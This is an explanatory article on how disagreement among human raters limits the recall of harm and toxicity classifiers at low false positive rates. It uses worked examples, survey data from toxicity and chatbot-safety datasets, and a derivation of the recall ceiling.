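# How rater disagreement limits the recall of harm classifiers at low false positive rates

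## Harm classifiers, false alarms and the labels they are tested on

A harm classifier is a model that scores a text for how likely it is to be harmful. News sites and social networks use these models to find abusive comments. Chatbot companies run them on users' requests and the chatbot's answers, to keep the chatbot from, for example, helping someone build a weapon. Nearly all of this text is harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flags even a few percent of it soon becomes a nuisance. Operators therefore usually set the classifier to flag only texts with very high scores.

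Developers train and test many harm classifiers on labels from human raters, who often disagree about whether a text is harmful. If two careful raters disagree about a comment, no classifier can agree with both. A poor test result is therefore hard to interpret, because the classifier may be missing harm or the labels may be ones that no classifier could reproduce.

### From a score to a flag

Suppose a newspaper uses a classifier to score reader comments on a scale from 0 to 1. The newspaper has chosen a threshold of 0.80, above which the software hides a comment until a moderator has looked at it. The comment "People like you should be driven out of this town" scores 0.87, so the software hides it. A rude remark about the mayor's haircut scores 0.35 and appears at once. If the newspaper lowers the threshold to 0.30, the software will catch more abuse but will also hide the haircut remark.

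A chatbot safeguard works the same way, but faster. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Anthropic built for its chatbot Claude. It is meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, especially when users seek it through jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. An input classifier checks the user's request, and an output classifier checks the answer while Claude is writing it. After every token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier updates its estimate of how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once that estimate passes the threshold.

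The later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), has two thresholds. The first classifier, which reuses Claude's internal computations and so adds very little compute, scores all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then decides based on a weighted average of the two scores. The first classifier can be allowed many false alarms, because a false alarm at that stage leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

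### Counting the errors

Say the newspaper tests its classifier on 10,000 comments, of which its raters labelled 200 harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Labelled harmless | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 218 | 9,782 | 10,000 |

Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of items labelled harmful that the classifier flags, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of items labelled harmless that it flags, here 98 of 9,800, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are labelled harmful, here 120 of 218, or 55%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are harmful, here 2%. Accuracy is nearly useless here because the classifier gets 98.2% of the comments right, and a classifier that never flagged anything would get 98%.

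Recall and FPR each use one row of the table, so they don't change when harm becomes rarer, provided the comments are still the same kinds of harmful and harmless comments. Precision falls, even though the classifier is just as good. If prevalence drops to 0.1%, the 10,000 comments contain 10 harmful ones. The classifier flags 6 of them, along with about 100 harmless comments, so precision falls from 55% to about 6%.

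### How low the false positive rate has to be

If a chatbot receives one million harmless requests a day, a classifier with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% wrongly blocks 10,000 of them, and one with an FPR of 0.1% blocks 1,000. The useful measure is therefore often low-FPR recall, which is the recall when the threshold is set to keep the FPR at or below a small stated value.

The Anthropic system shows how developers choose such a setting. An early prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much to deploy. For the next version, Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false alarms, then searched for the pair of thresholds that stopped the most jailbreaks within those limits. They allowed the FPR to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. They set looser limits of 5% on single-turn WildChat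 queries and on OR-Bench, a set of prompts that look harmful but aren't. On 5,000 conversations sampled from real traffic, the resulting system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a rough figure because it reflects a net increase of only 19 refused conversations.

Cunningham and colleagues report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system, which they ran in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. They also report a rate of 0.073% for their rebuilt version of the older design, with freshly calibrated thresholds, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% happened before the new design came in. The new design did improve resistance to attack. Testers found serious vulnerabilities in it at a rate of 0.005 per thousand attempts, against 0.019 for the rebuilt older system, at a broadly similar refusal rate.

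Neither 0.38% nor 0.05% is a false positive rate. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's announcement of the newer system, gives both as rates on "harmless queries", but the two papers measured refusals over traffic of every kind, and some of the refused requests were presumably harmful. The two quantities are related like this:

refusal rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × FPR

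If 0.02% of requests are harmful and the classifier catches 90% of them, then 0.018 percentage points of the 0.05% are correct refusals, and the FPR is about 0.032%. If no requests are harmful, the FPR is the full 0.05%. So for any classifier that does better than chance, the share of traffic it flags is an upper bound on its FPR, and a tighter estimate requires labeling the traffic. The 0.38% is not an upper bound, because it is an increase over what Claude refused without the classifiers. It leaves out harmless requests that the classifiers flagged and Claude would have refused anyway.

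Operators sometimes choose to accept a higher FPR. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that biological misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked queries went to a less capable model, which made false alarms less disruptive than outright refusals. By August 2026, Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it, and biology queries fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic still blocks some requests that are very likely benign, as what it calls a safety margin.

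### Why the area under the curve can mislead

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against FPR as the threshold moves from the highest score to the lowest. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

The AUC gives every part of the FPR axis the same weight, so the stretch below 0.1% can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Two made-up classifiers show how much recall in that stretch can differ with little effect on the AUC.

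- Classifier A scores 90% of the harmful items above every harmless item, and ranks the other 10% no better than chance. Its AUC is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.
- Classifier B scores every harmful item above 90% of the harmless ones, but cannot tell the harmful items from the remaining 10%. Its AUC is also 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95.

At an FPR of 0.1%, classifier A catches 90% of the harm and classifier B catches 1%. At that FPR, classifier B can flag only a hundredth of the harmless items it cannot distinguish from harmful ones, so it also catches only a hundredth of the harmful items mixed in with them.

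The effect is less extreme in real curves, but it is easy to find. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots two curves with equal AUC. At an FPR of 10%, one reaches 80% recall and the other 50%. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared language models that wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict with the same models answering directly. For a model that checks whether answers are supported by their source documents, reasoning improved the AUC but lowered recall at FPRs below 1%. Their explanation is that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so the harmless texts a model gets wrong score as high as harmful ones, and no threshold can separate them.

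Other summary numbers have the same weakness. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) tested two safety classifiers with nearly equal average F1 scores (82.9 and 82.1), which combine precision and recall at a single threshold. At an FPR of 1%, one had a recall of 44.8% and the other 10.1%. Low recall at that FPR is common on public benchmarks. Antivirus vendors met this problem long ago, and recall at a fixed FPR is a popular measure among them, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023).

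Recall at a low FPR has its own weakness, though, because it depends on the labels of a few comments. In the newspaper's test, which has 9,800 harmless comments, an FPR of 0.1% allows nine false alarms. The threshold must therefore exclude the tenth-highest-scoring comment labeled harmless. If a few of those top ten are really abuse that the raters let pass, the measured recall will be wrong because of the labels rather than the classifier.

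### Where the labels come from

A reference label is the label that counts as correct in a test. Developers often start with written guidelines that define harm and give examples of harmful and harmless items. Several raters, often three or five, then read each item and vote without seeing one another's answers. The developer keeps the majority vote as a hard label, a single yes or no.

Majority voting works well for correcting careless mistakes. If each of three raters misreads a clear-cut comment 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. This calculation applies only if the comment has a right answer that the raters are trying to find. When they have all read the comment properly and judge it differently, the majority only records which view had more supporters on that panel.

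The hard label also discards the vote count. A comment that all five raters call harmful gets the same label as one that three of five call harmful. A comment with two votes gets the opposite label, though it differs from the three-vote comment by one person's opinion. These votes estimate the rater fraction, η(x), which is the probability that a rater drawn at random from a stated population calls item x harmful. If η is 0.95, a fresh panel of five would return a harmless verdict about once in a thousand tries. If η is 0.6, it would do so 32% of the time. Items with a rater fraction far from both 0 and 1 are called contested items, and the hard label doesn't show which items are contested. A soft label, the fraction of raters who said yes, preserves the split but not which raters were on each side.

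Some reference labels involve no panel. A language model wrote the training texts used by Sharma and colleagues, following a list of permitted and restricted topics. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of potentially harmful conversations at an FPR of 1%, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Conversations counted as potentially harmful if a stronger classifier, also a prompted model, had flagged them. The 78% is therefore recall measured against that classifier's labels, and any harm it failed to flag does not count as a miss.

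### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their own usual rates. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item, who need not be the same people each time. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and also works with missing ratings and graded scales. All three chance-corrected measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 when agreement is no better than chance.

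Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, can be much lower when harm is rare, even if raters agree just as often. Suppose two raters label 1,000 comments and disagree on 100, with each rater calling 50 of those 100 harmful. If they agree that 450 comments are harmful and 450 are harmless, each rater has called half the comments harmful. Chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If they instead agree that 20 comments are harmful and 880 are harmless, each rater has called 7% of the comments harmful. Chance agreement is 0.07² + 0.93² = 0.87, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23.

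So kappas from datasets with different shares of harm are not comparable, which is a fair criticism of the statistic. But the low kappa here also reflects real disagreement about which comments are harmful. At least one rater flagged 120 of those comments, but both flagged only 20. If one rater's labels are the reference and the other rater is graded as a classifier, recall is 20 out of 70, or 29%, and the FPR is 50 out of 930, or 5.4%. That FPR is more than five times a 1% limit, even though the raters' raw agreement is 90%.

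## How often raters disagree about harm, and why

Real raters produce numbers similar to those in the invented example. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) had two people read 1,050 chatbot answers and decide whether each one complied with a malicious request. They agreed on 92.6% of the answers. One marked 161 as harmful and the other 103, so both must have marked 93 of the same answers. If the first person's labels are treated as correct, the second has a recall of 58% at an FPR of 1.1%. With the roles swapped, recall is 90% and the FPR is 7.2%. Both FPRs would probably be lower on the full dataset, where about 4% of the answers are harmful, compared with 16% in this sample, and more of the rest are plainly harmless.

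### Four reasons for disagreement

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes disagreement that would shrink if raters had more time, context or expertise from disagreement that would remain. Most disagreements result from accidental errors, missing context, gaps in the definition of harm or differing values.

A slip is a label that the rater would take back on a second look. *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) found that raters had labeled a tweet as hate speech when it asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" Redskins, an American football team. The team's name is a slur, but the tweet objects to it, and the raters had probably skimmed. Adding raters usually fixes slips, unless many raters make the same one. In DICES, a set of chatbot conversations, raters were supposed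 to judge only the chatbot's reply, but *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that some raters marked safe replies as unsafe because the user had been abusive.

Other comments don't contain enough information to judge whether they are harmful. *Modeling Subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in Toxic Comment Identification* (Dutta, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Another great 'zinger'. You're an amusing fellow." This could be harassment or harmless sarcasm. The rest of the thread would probably settle it, but a rater who sees only the comment has to guess. A classifier that scores comments one at a time also has to guess, even if the raters saw the thread.

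Raters can disagree when the definition of harm doesn't cover the case at hand. In some DICES conversations, the user says something objectionable and the chatbot changes the subject. Safety experts labelled such replies safe, but Oesterling and colleagues found that some raters labelled them unsafe, apparently because the chatbot hadn't objected to the remark. The policy is unclear on whether changing the subject is enough, so both labels are defensible until someone writes a ruling.

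Differing values are harder to deal with. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) reports five ratings of a sarcastic tweet, apparently about reparations for slavery. The ratings had a variance of 3.2, and the maximum for five ratings on that scale is 4.8. All five raters could have understood the tweet and still disagreed about whether it was an attack on Black Americans or ordinary political argument. A platform can write a rule for such tweets, but it has to choose one side. People who agree that a comment is toxic may also disagree about what should happen to it. In the same survey, 30% of participants would never have removed a comment from a platform, and a tenth of those had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

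These causes overlap because clarifying a vague policy often means choosing between values, as Oesterling and colleagues point out. A three-to-two vote looks the same whatever caused the split. Some of the disagreement also comes from individual raters, who sometimes label an item differently when they see it again.

### Toxic comments

Davidson and colleagues sampled about 25,000 tweets containing words that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three crowd workers sorted each tweet into hate speech, merely offensive language, or neither. Of the 24,802 tweets that received a majority label, 5% were labeled hate speech by most of their raters and only 1.3% by all of them. So raters were unanimous on about a quarter of the hateful tweets, compared with 70% of the offensive ones and 71% of those that were neither. The crowdsourcing company reported 92% agreement, but most of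 that came from the offensive tweets, which made up three quarters of the sample.

A worker who disagreed that a tweet was hateful may still have called it offensive, so a classifier meant to catch all abusive language would face less disagreement on these tweets than one meant to catch only hate speech. The word list also affects the disagreement rate, because it brought in many borderline tweets and left out hateful ones that use none of its words.

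Newer labels for the same three categories are not much more consistent. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 over all its samples of tweets. Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.61 in the samples from English-speaking countries.

Recall at a low false positive rate depends most on the comments a classifier scores highest. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues took 80 comments from each tenth of the 0-to-1 scale used by Perspective, a toxicity classifier made by Google's Jigsaw unit, and had five people rate each comment. Agreement was 90% on comments scoring below 0.1, 65% on those between 0.5 and 0.6, and 80% on those above 0.9. Raters thus disagreed about twice as often on the highest-scoring comments as on the lowest-scoring ones.

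In the main survey, 17,280 people in the United States rated comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale, again with five raters per comment. Kumar and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". By that standard, only about half of the comments scoring above 0.9 were toxic (the paper gives 45%, 50% and 51% in different places), as were 37% of those scoring between 0.8 and 0.9.

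The paper summarises the first result as half of the participants agreeing with Perspective, but the figure refers to comments, not people. It also combines classifier errors with disagreement among raters. For example, Perspective made a classifier error when it gave 0.83 to "holy shit, you are perfect!", which all five raters found not at all toxic. Among the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, 82 contained profanity that didn't bother the participants, and a better classifier would fix those errors.

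Five raters split over a tweet that mocked someone as "a weirdo making memes online all day". Two called it very toxic, one moderately, one slightly and one not at all, so with the cutoff at "moderately toxic" it would be labeled toxic by three votes to two. Kumar and colleagues also report some disagreement on 85% of comments, but this overstates the problem for yes-or-no labels, because a split between "very" and "extremely" toxic counts as disagreement. They also deliberately included more comments from the score ranges where raters disagreed most.

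Jigsaw released about two million comments posted on the Civil Comments platform between 2015 and 2017. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (Villate-Castillo, Del Ser and Sanz, 2024) reports that 8,899 people rated them, with at least three raters per comment and sometimes thousands. The majority label is toxic for 7.9% of the comments. The data include the share of raters who called each comment toxic, but with three raters that share can only be 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1.

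The roughly 388,000 comments with ten or more raters are more informative. By the figures of Villate-Castillo and colleagues, 38.5% of them are toxic, so this group holds about nine in ten of all the comments that a majority called toxic. They score each comment's disagreement as

d = 1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

where a is the share of raters who called it toxic. Unanimous comments score 0 and evenly split ones score 1. Most comments in the group score between 0.4 and 0.8, which means that between 20% and 40% of their raters went against the majority. Those scores cover toxic and harmless comments together, though, so they don't give the number of toxic comments that were close to unanimous.

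Professional experience does not seem to make raters agree much more. Dutta and colleagues calculated a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.14 for the original Jigsaw toxicity labels, then had two pools of experts rate 50 of the comments. The six experts with at least five years' experience of subjective rating tasks reached an alpha of 0.27, and the four with one year reached 0.40. Fifty comments, chosen to cover different levels of disagreement, are too few to conclude that experience reduces agreement, but both pools were far from consensus.

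### Who the raters are

Kumar and colleagues estimated how personal traits change the odds that someone calls a random comment toxic, holding their other traits constant.

| Trait | Compared with | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 |
| Has been a target of toxic content | Has not | 1.48 |
| Parent | Not a parent | 1.33 |
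| Aged 18 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.24 |
| Racial or ethnic minority | Non-minority | 1.13 |
| Has witnessed toxic content | Has not | 0.78 |

Differences between men and women were not statistically significant. Multiplying the odds by 1.64 raises a 50% chance of calling a comment toxic to 62%, but a 90% chance only to 94%. If the multipliers hold across comments, the choice of raters mostly affects contested comments.

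These are differences between group averages, and people within a group also disagree a great deal. In 2022, African American raters, LGBTQ raters and a control group re-rated some of the Jigsaw comments. The African American and LGBTQ raters found the comments more toxic than the control group did. Yet Dutta and colleagues found a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.24 within the control group and 0.20 among the African American raters, compared with 0.18 between the two groups, so recruiting everyone from a single group would have removed very little of the disagreement.

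Kumar and colleagues' threshold experiment supports the same conclusion. Setting Perspective's threshold separately for each age group improved accuracy by 21% over a single threshold for everyone, and grouping by other demographic traits helped less. Giving each person their own threshold improved accuracy by 86%. The 86% is probably too high, since each person rated only 20 comments and the thresholds appear to have been chosen and scored on the same ones.

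### Chatbot conversations

Most datasets have too few raters per item to measure a rater fraction well. With five raters, the standard error for an evenly split item is 0.22. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more raters per item. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers dropped 19 people for careless work, leaving 104 ratings per conversation, which lowers the standard error to 0.05. Another part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in the United States and India.

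A rater's verdict on a conversation counted as unsafe if they answered yes to any of 16 questions, on topics from immediate physical harm to endorsing a brand. About 33% of the verdicts were unsafe, 6% were unsure and the rest were safe. Even with this broad definition, the crowd was more lenient than the company's safety experts. They disagreed on 34% of conversations. The experts called 30% of all conversations unsafe when the crowd majority called them safe, and the reverse happened in 4%. So a classifier that reproduced the crowd majority perfectly would still miss many of the conversations the experts called unsafe.

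Agreement figures for safety datasets depend heavily on whose labels are compared. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) reports about 92% agreement on PKU-SafeRLHF and 93% on WildGuardMix, two collections of prompts and chatbot answers with safety labels. Both figures measure how often the dataset's own labels match those of GPT-5-Nano, a language model that applied a written safety policy, not how often people agree with each other.

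Human agreement data are also available for WildGuardMix. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) had three people label each of 1,725 prompt-answer pairs in its test set. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports human agreement on 225 prompts from a set built to target borderline cases. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares individual raters' labels with a language model's labels on items in 13 language settings.

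| Dataset | Labels compared | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (Sandoval and Topcu) | GPT-5-Nano and dataset labels | 92% | 0.84 |
| WildGuardMix (Sandoval and Topcu) | GPT-5-Nano and dataset labels | 93% | 0.77 |
| WildGuardMix test set, harmful prompts (Rao and colleagues) | Three people | – | 0.55 |
| WildGuardMix test set, harmful answers (Rao and colleagues) | Three people | – | 0.50 |
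| Compliance with malicious requests (Mishra and colleagues) | Two people | 93% | 0.66 |
| Compliance with malicious requests (Mishra and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and one of those people | 95% | 0.83 |
| Borderline prompts (*Paved with True Intents*) | Pairs of people | – | 0.55 |
| All items (*BabelSafe*) | Individual people and model-made labels | 82% | – |
| Answers near a policy boundary (*BabelSafe*) | Individual people and model-made labels | 73% | – |

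On WildGuardMix, the language model agrees with the dataset's labels more than people agree with one another. One likely reason is that another language model produced many of those labels. GPT-4 labelled much of the training data, and Sandoval and Topcu used 11,708 items, far more than the 1,725 pairs that people labelled for the test set. When Rao and colleagues compared 500 of GPT-4's labels with the human majority, the two matched on 92% of items for whether the prompt was harmful, but only 82% for whether the answer was.

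Rao and colleagues also asked raters whether the chatbot had refused the request. The same people, reading the same answers, agreed more on this more factual question (kappa 0.72) than on whether the answer was harmful (kappa 0.50). Even with the relevant safety rule in front of them, the *BabelSafe* raters disagreed with the dataset's label 27% of the time on answers written to fall close to the boundary.

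Language models also disagree about harm when they are used as raters. Oesterling and colleagues had five models label answers about drugs and weapons, and each pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. A developer who uses only one model gets consistent labels, but another model would have labeled some of the answers differently.

### Why kappa does not give the recall ceiling

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) repeats a common rule of thumb that a kappa above 0.6 is acceptable and one above 0.8 is strong. We can't infer from either threshold how much harm a classifier could catch at a low FPR, because kappa averages over all the items, while low-FPR recall depends on how many items nearly everyone calls harmful.

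Suppose five people rate 1,000 comments in each of two datasets, with these results:

| Votes for "harmful" | Comments in dataset A | Comments in dataset B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 30 | 0 |
| 4 of 5 | 0 | 50 |
| 1 of 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 of 5 | 920 | 950 |

Each dataset has 200 harmful votes out of 5,000, and each has 50 comments with a single dissenter. Raw agreement between pairs of raters is therefore 98% in both, chance agreement is 92.3%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.74.

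Suppose that these vote shares are the true rater fractions, and that the reference label is the vote of one new rater. On average, the new rater will call 40 comments harmful and 960 harmless in either dataset, so an FPR of 0.1% allows about one false alarm. In dataset A, a classifier given every rater fraction can flag the 30 unanimous comments without any false alarms, for a recall of about 75%. In dataset B, even the comments most often rated harmful have a one in five chance of being a false alarm, so the classifier can flag only about five of them, for a recall of about 10%.

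At an FPR of 1%, which allows nine or ten false alarms, recall becomes higher in dataset B than in dataset A. The classifier can flag 48 of the 50 contested comments in dataset B, for a recall of 96%. In dataset A, it has already flagged all the unanimous comments, and the extra false alarms only let it add comments that one rater in five calls harmful, so recall rises only to 81%.

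## The highest recall possible under each meaning of a correct label

The recall figures for datasets A and B assume that the reference label is the vote of one new rater. If the majority of all possible raters decided the labels instead, all 50 contested comments in dataset B would be labeled harmful, because four in five people call each one harmful, and the other 950 would be labeled harmless. The same classifier, given the rater fractions, could then flag exactly those 50, so its recall at an FPR of 0.1% would rise from 10% to 100% with no change to the comments or raters.

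The recall ceiling is the highest recall any classifier can reach at a given FPR. It is undefined until the reference label is also specified.

### Four reference labels

An invented comment about a local councillor reads, "Only a fool would trust that woman with the school budget." If 60% of the newspaper's readers would call it harmful, its rater fraction η is 0.60. Whether it counts as harmful in a test depends on who decides the correct label.

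| Reference label | Who decides | Chance of the label "harmful" |
|---|---|---|
| Random rater's vote | One reader, drawn at random | 60% |
| Small-panel majority | Three readers, drawn at random | 65% |
| Population majority | All readers | 100% |
| Policy ruling | An editor applying written rules | 0% or 100%, depending on the rules |

For the panel of three, the 65% is the chance that all three readers vote "harmful" (0.6³ = 21.6%) plus the chance that exactly two do (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 43.2%). The population majority always labels the comment harmful, because 60% is more than half. The editor may disagree with most readers. If the paper's rules allow insults about how officials do their jobs, the editor rules the comment "harmless", and a classifier that flags it raises a false alarm.

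Large platforms rely heavily on written rules. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes the policies platforms give frontline reviewers as "black and white codes", which leave as little as possible to personal judgement. Specialist teams can weigh hard cases more carefully, but they only have time for a tiny fraction of decisions.

Detailed rules make labels more repeatable. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment on 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. Raters given detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech reached a kappa of 0.78, compared with 0.15 for raters given only a short definition. Agreement was just as low among raters asked whether they personally felt a tweet was hateful.

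Even at a kappa of 0.78, two people applying the same rules disagree on some tweets, so some rulings depend on who makes them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure for such cases in the evaluation of AI models' answers. A senior expert normally settles a disputed item. If the experts disagree for reasons beyond an unclear task, a larger group of experts decides under the same guidelines, by majority vote if they can't agree. The label from such a vote has the form of a policy ruling, but in calculating the highest possible recall it counts as the majority view of a panel drawn from a population of experts.

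### The ceiling against a random rater

To test a classifier against random raters, draw a comment at random, then draw a rater at random to label it. Let "flag" be 1 if the classifier flags the comment and 0 if it doesn't, let E stand for the average over all comments, and let π be the average of η. Then π is also the prevalence, because it is the chance that a random rater calls a random comment harmful. The two rates are:

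recall = E[η × flag] / π

FPR = E[(1 − η) × flag] / (1 − π)

The numerator of the first fraction is the share of all comments that the classifier flags and the rater calls harmful. The numerator of the second is the share that the classifier flags and the rater calls harmless. *Data-Driven Estimation of the False Positive Rate of the Bayes Binary Classifier* (Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, 2024) derives the FPR formula for a classifier that flags every item with η of at least 0.5, the rule that makes the fewest errors overall. The same reasoning works for any other rule.

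On average, flagging a comment adds η to the count of hits and 1 − η to the count of false alarms. Comments with an η of 0.95 bring 19 hits for every false alarm, those with an η of 0.60 bring 1.5, and those with an η of 0.30 bring fewer than one hit for every two false alarms. A classifier therefore achieves the highest recall at a fixed FPR by flagging comments in descending order of η until it reaches the FPR limit. If it reaches the limit partway through a group of comments with the same η, it flags a random part of the group.

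The proof takes a few lines. Let rule R flag comments in this order, with a cut-off at η = t, and let it use the whole allowance. Let R′ be any other rule that stays within the allowance. For each comment, let d be R's flag minus the flag of R′. Above the cut-off R flags everything, so d can't be negative there, and below the cut-off R flags nothing, so d can't be positive. The product d × (η − t) is therefore never negative, and averaging it over all comments gives E[ηd] ≥ t × E[d]. Since E[d] equals E[ηd] + E[(1 − η)d], this rearranges to:

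(1 − t) × E[ηd] ≥ t × E[(1 − η)d]

The right-hand side is zero or more, because R raises at least as many false alarms as R′. So E[ηd] is also zero or more, which means R catches at least as much harm as R′.

This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests, applied to classifiers. *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics* uses the lemma to show that, at every FPR, the ROC curve of η is at least as high as that of any other score. The ROC curve depends only on the order of the scores, so *Ranking Data with Continuous Labels through Oriented Recursive Partitions* (2018) describes the optimal scores as the strictly increasing transformations of η. A classifier only has to rank the comment about the councillor above the ones to which fewer readers would object, without estimating that 60% of readers would object to it.

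The ceiling must be calculated from an η that depends only on the classifier's input. If raters read the whole thread and the classifier receives only the comment, the relevant η is an average over all the threads in which that comment might appear. Averaging pulls the values away from 0 and 1, so the ceiling can only stay the same or fall.

Dividing the recall formula by the FPR formula gives a quick check on any claimed result:

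recall / FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − π) / π]

Here p is the classifier's precision, which can't be higher than the highest rater fraction in the data. In dataset B the highest rater fraction is 0.80 and π is 0.04, so recall can be at most 4 × 24 = 96 times the FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, no classifier can have recall above 9.6%.

### Ten thousand comments

A larger invented example has a more realistic mix, in which most comments are plainly harmless and some divide the raters.

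| Rater fraction η | Comments | Expected "harmful" votes | Expected "harmless" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| 0.60 | 300 | 180 | 120 |
| 0.30 | 700 | 210 | 490 |
| 0.01 | 8,800 | 88 | 8,712 |
| Total | 10,000 | 668 | 9,332 |

Each comment's reference label is one vote from a randomly chosen rater. The classifier's score is exactly η, so no other classifier can achieve higher recall at the same false positive rate.

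An FPR of 1% allows 93.3 false alarms. Flagging all 200 comments with an η of 0.95 produces 10 false alarms and catches 190 harmful votes. The remaining 83.3 false alarms are enough to flag 208 of the 300 comments with an η of 0.60, at 0.4 false alarms each, which catches another 125 harmful votes. Recall is 315 out of 668, or 47%.

An FPR of 0.1% allows 9.3 false alarms. The classifier reaches this limit after flagging 187 of the 200 comments in the top group. By then it has caught 177 harmful votes, for a recall of 26.5%.

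This classifier cannot be improved, though someone who saw only its AUC of 0.915 and recall of 26.5% would probably conclude that it needed work. Even the rule with the fewest errors, which flags all 500 comments with an η above 0.5, has a recall of only 55%, and its FPR of 1.4% exceeds the 1% limit.

At an FPR of 1%, the classifier misses 353 harmful votes. Of these, 55 are on comments that most raters call harmful, and the other 298 are on comments that most raters call harmless. So about five-sixths of the votes counted as missed harm are minority opinions, though some of those in the group with an η of 0.01 are probably accidental.

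Slips become a much bigger problem when harm is rare. Suppose the newspaper adds 990,000 ordinary comments to the 10,000. If no rater would ever call any of them harmful, the ceiling at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 26.5% to 87%, because the limit now allows 999 false alarms, enough to flag every contested comment. If one rater in a hundred would call each of them harmful, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, the new comments add 9,900 harmful votes that no classifier could predict. The ceiling is then 5.5% instead of 87%, even though a 1% rate of careless votes would hardly affect raw agreement.

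### What a larger panel changes

Ranking comments by η is optimal for a panel of any size, just as it is for a single rater, but the classifier's measured recall changes. The ranking stays optimal because the probability that a panel votes "harmful" increases with η, the share of people who object to the comment. For a panel of three, that probability is 3η² − 2η³.

In the example, a panel of three labels a comment harmful 99.3% of the time if its η is 0.95, 64.8% if it is 0.60, 21.6% if it is 0.30, and 0.03% if it is 0.01. This gives 547 harmful labels, and an FPR of 1% allows 94.5 false alarms. Flagging the 200 comments with an η of 0.95 produces 1.5 false alarms. The remaining 93 allow the classifier to flag 264 of the 300 comments with an η of 0.60, so recall is 370 out of 547, or 68%. The same calculation gives the other rows of this table.

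| Reference label | Comments labelled harmful | Ceiling at 1% FPR | Ceiling at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random rater | 668 | 47% | 26.5% |
| Majority of 3 | 547 | 68% | 39% |
| Majority of 5 | 519 | 78% | 42% |
| Majority of 11 | 481 | 89% | 48% |
| Majority of 101 | 494 | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of the population | 500 | 100% | 100% |

The population majority labels 500 comments harmful, and these have the 500 highest scores, so the classifier finds all of them without a false alarm. A panel of 101 raters mislabels only about six of the 300 comments with an η of 0.60, which is fewer than the nine false alarms that the 0.1% limit allows. A panel of 11 mislabels about 74 of those 300.

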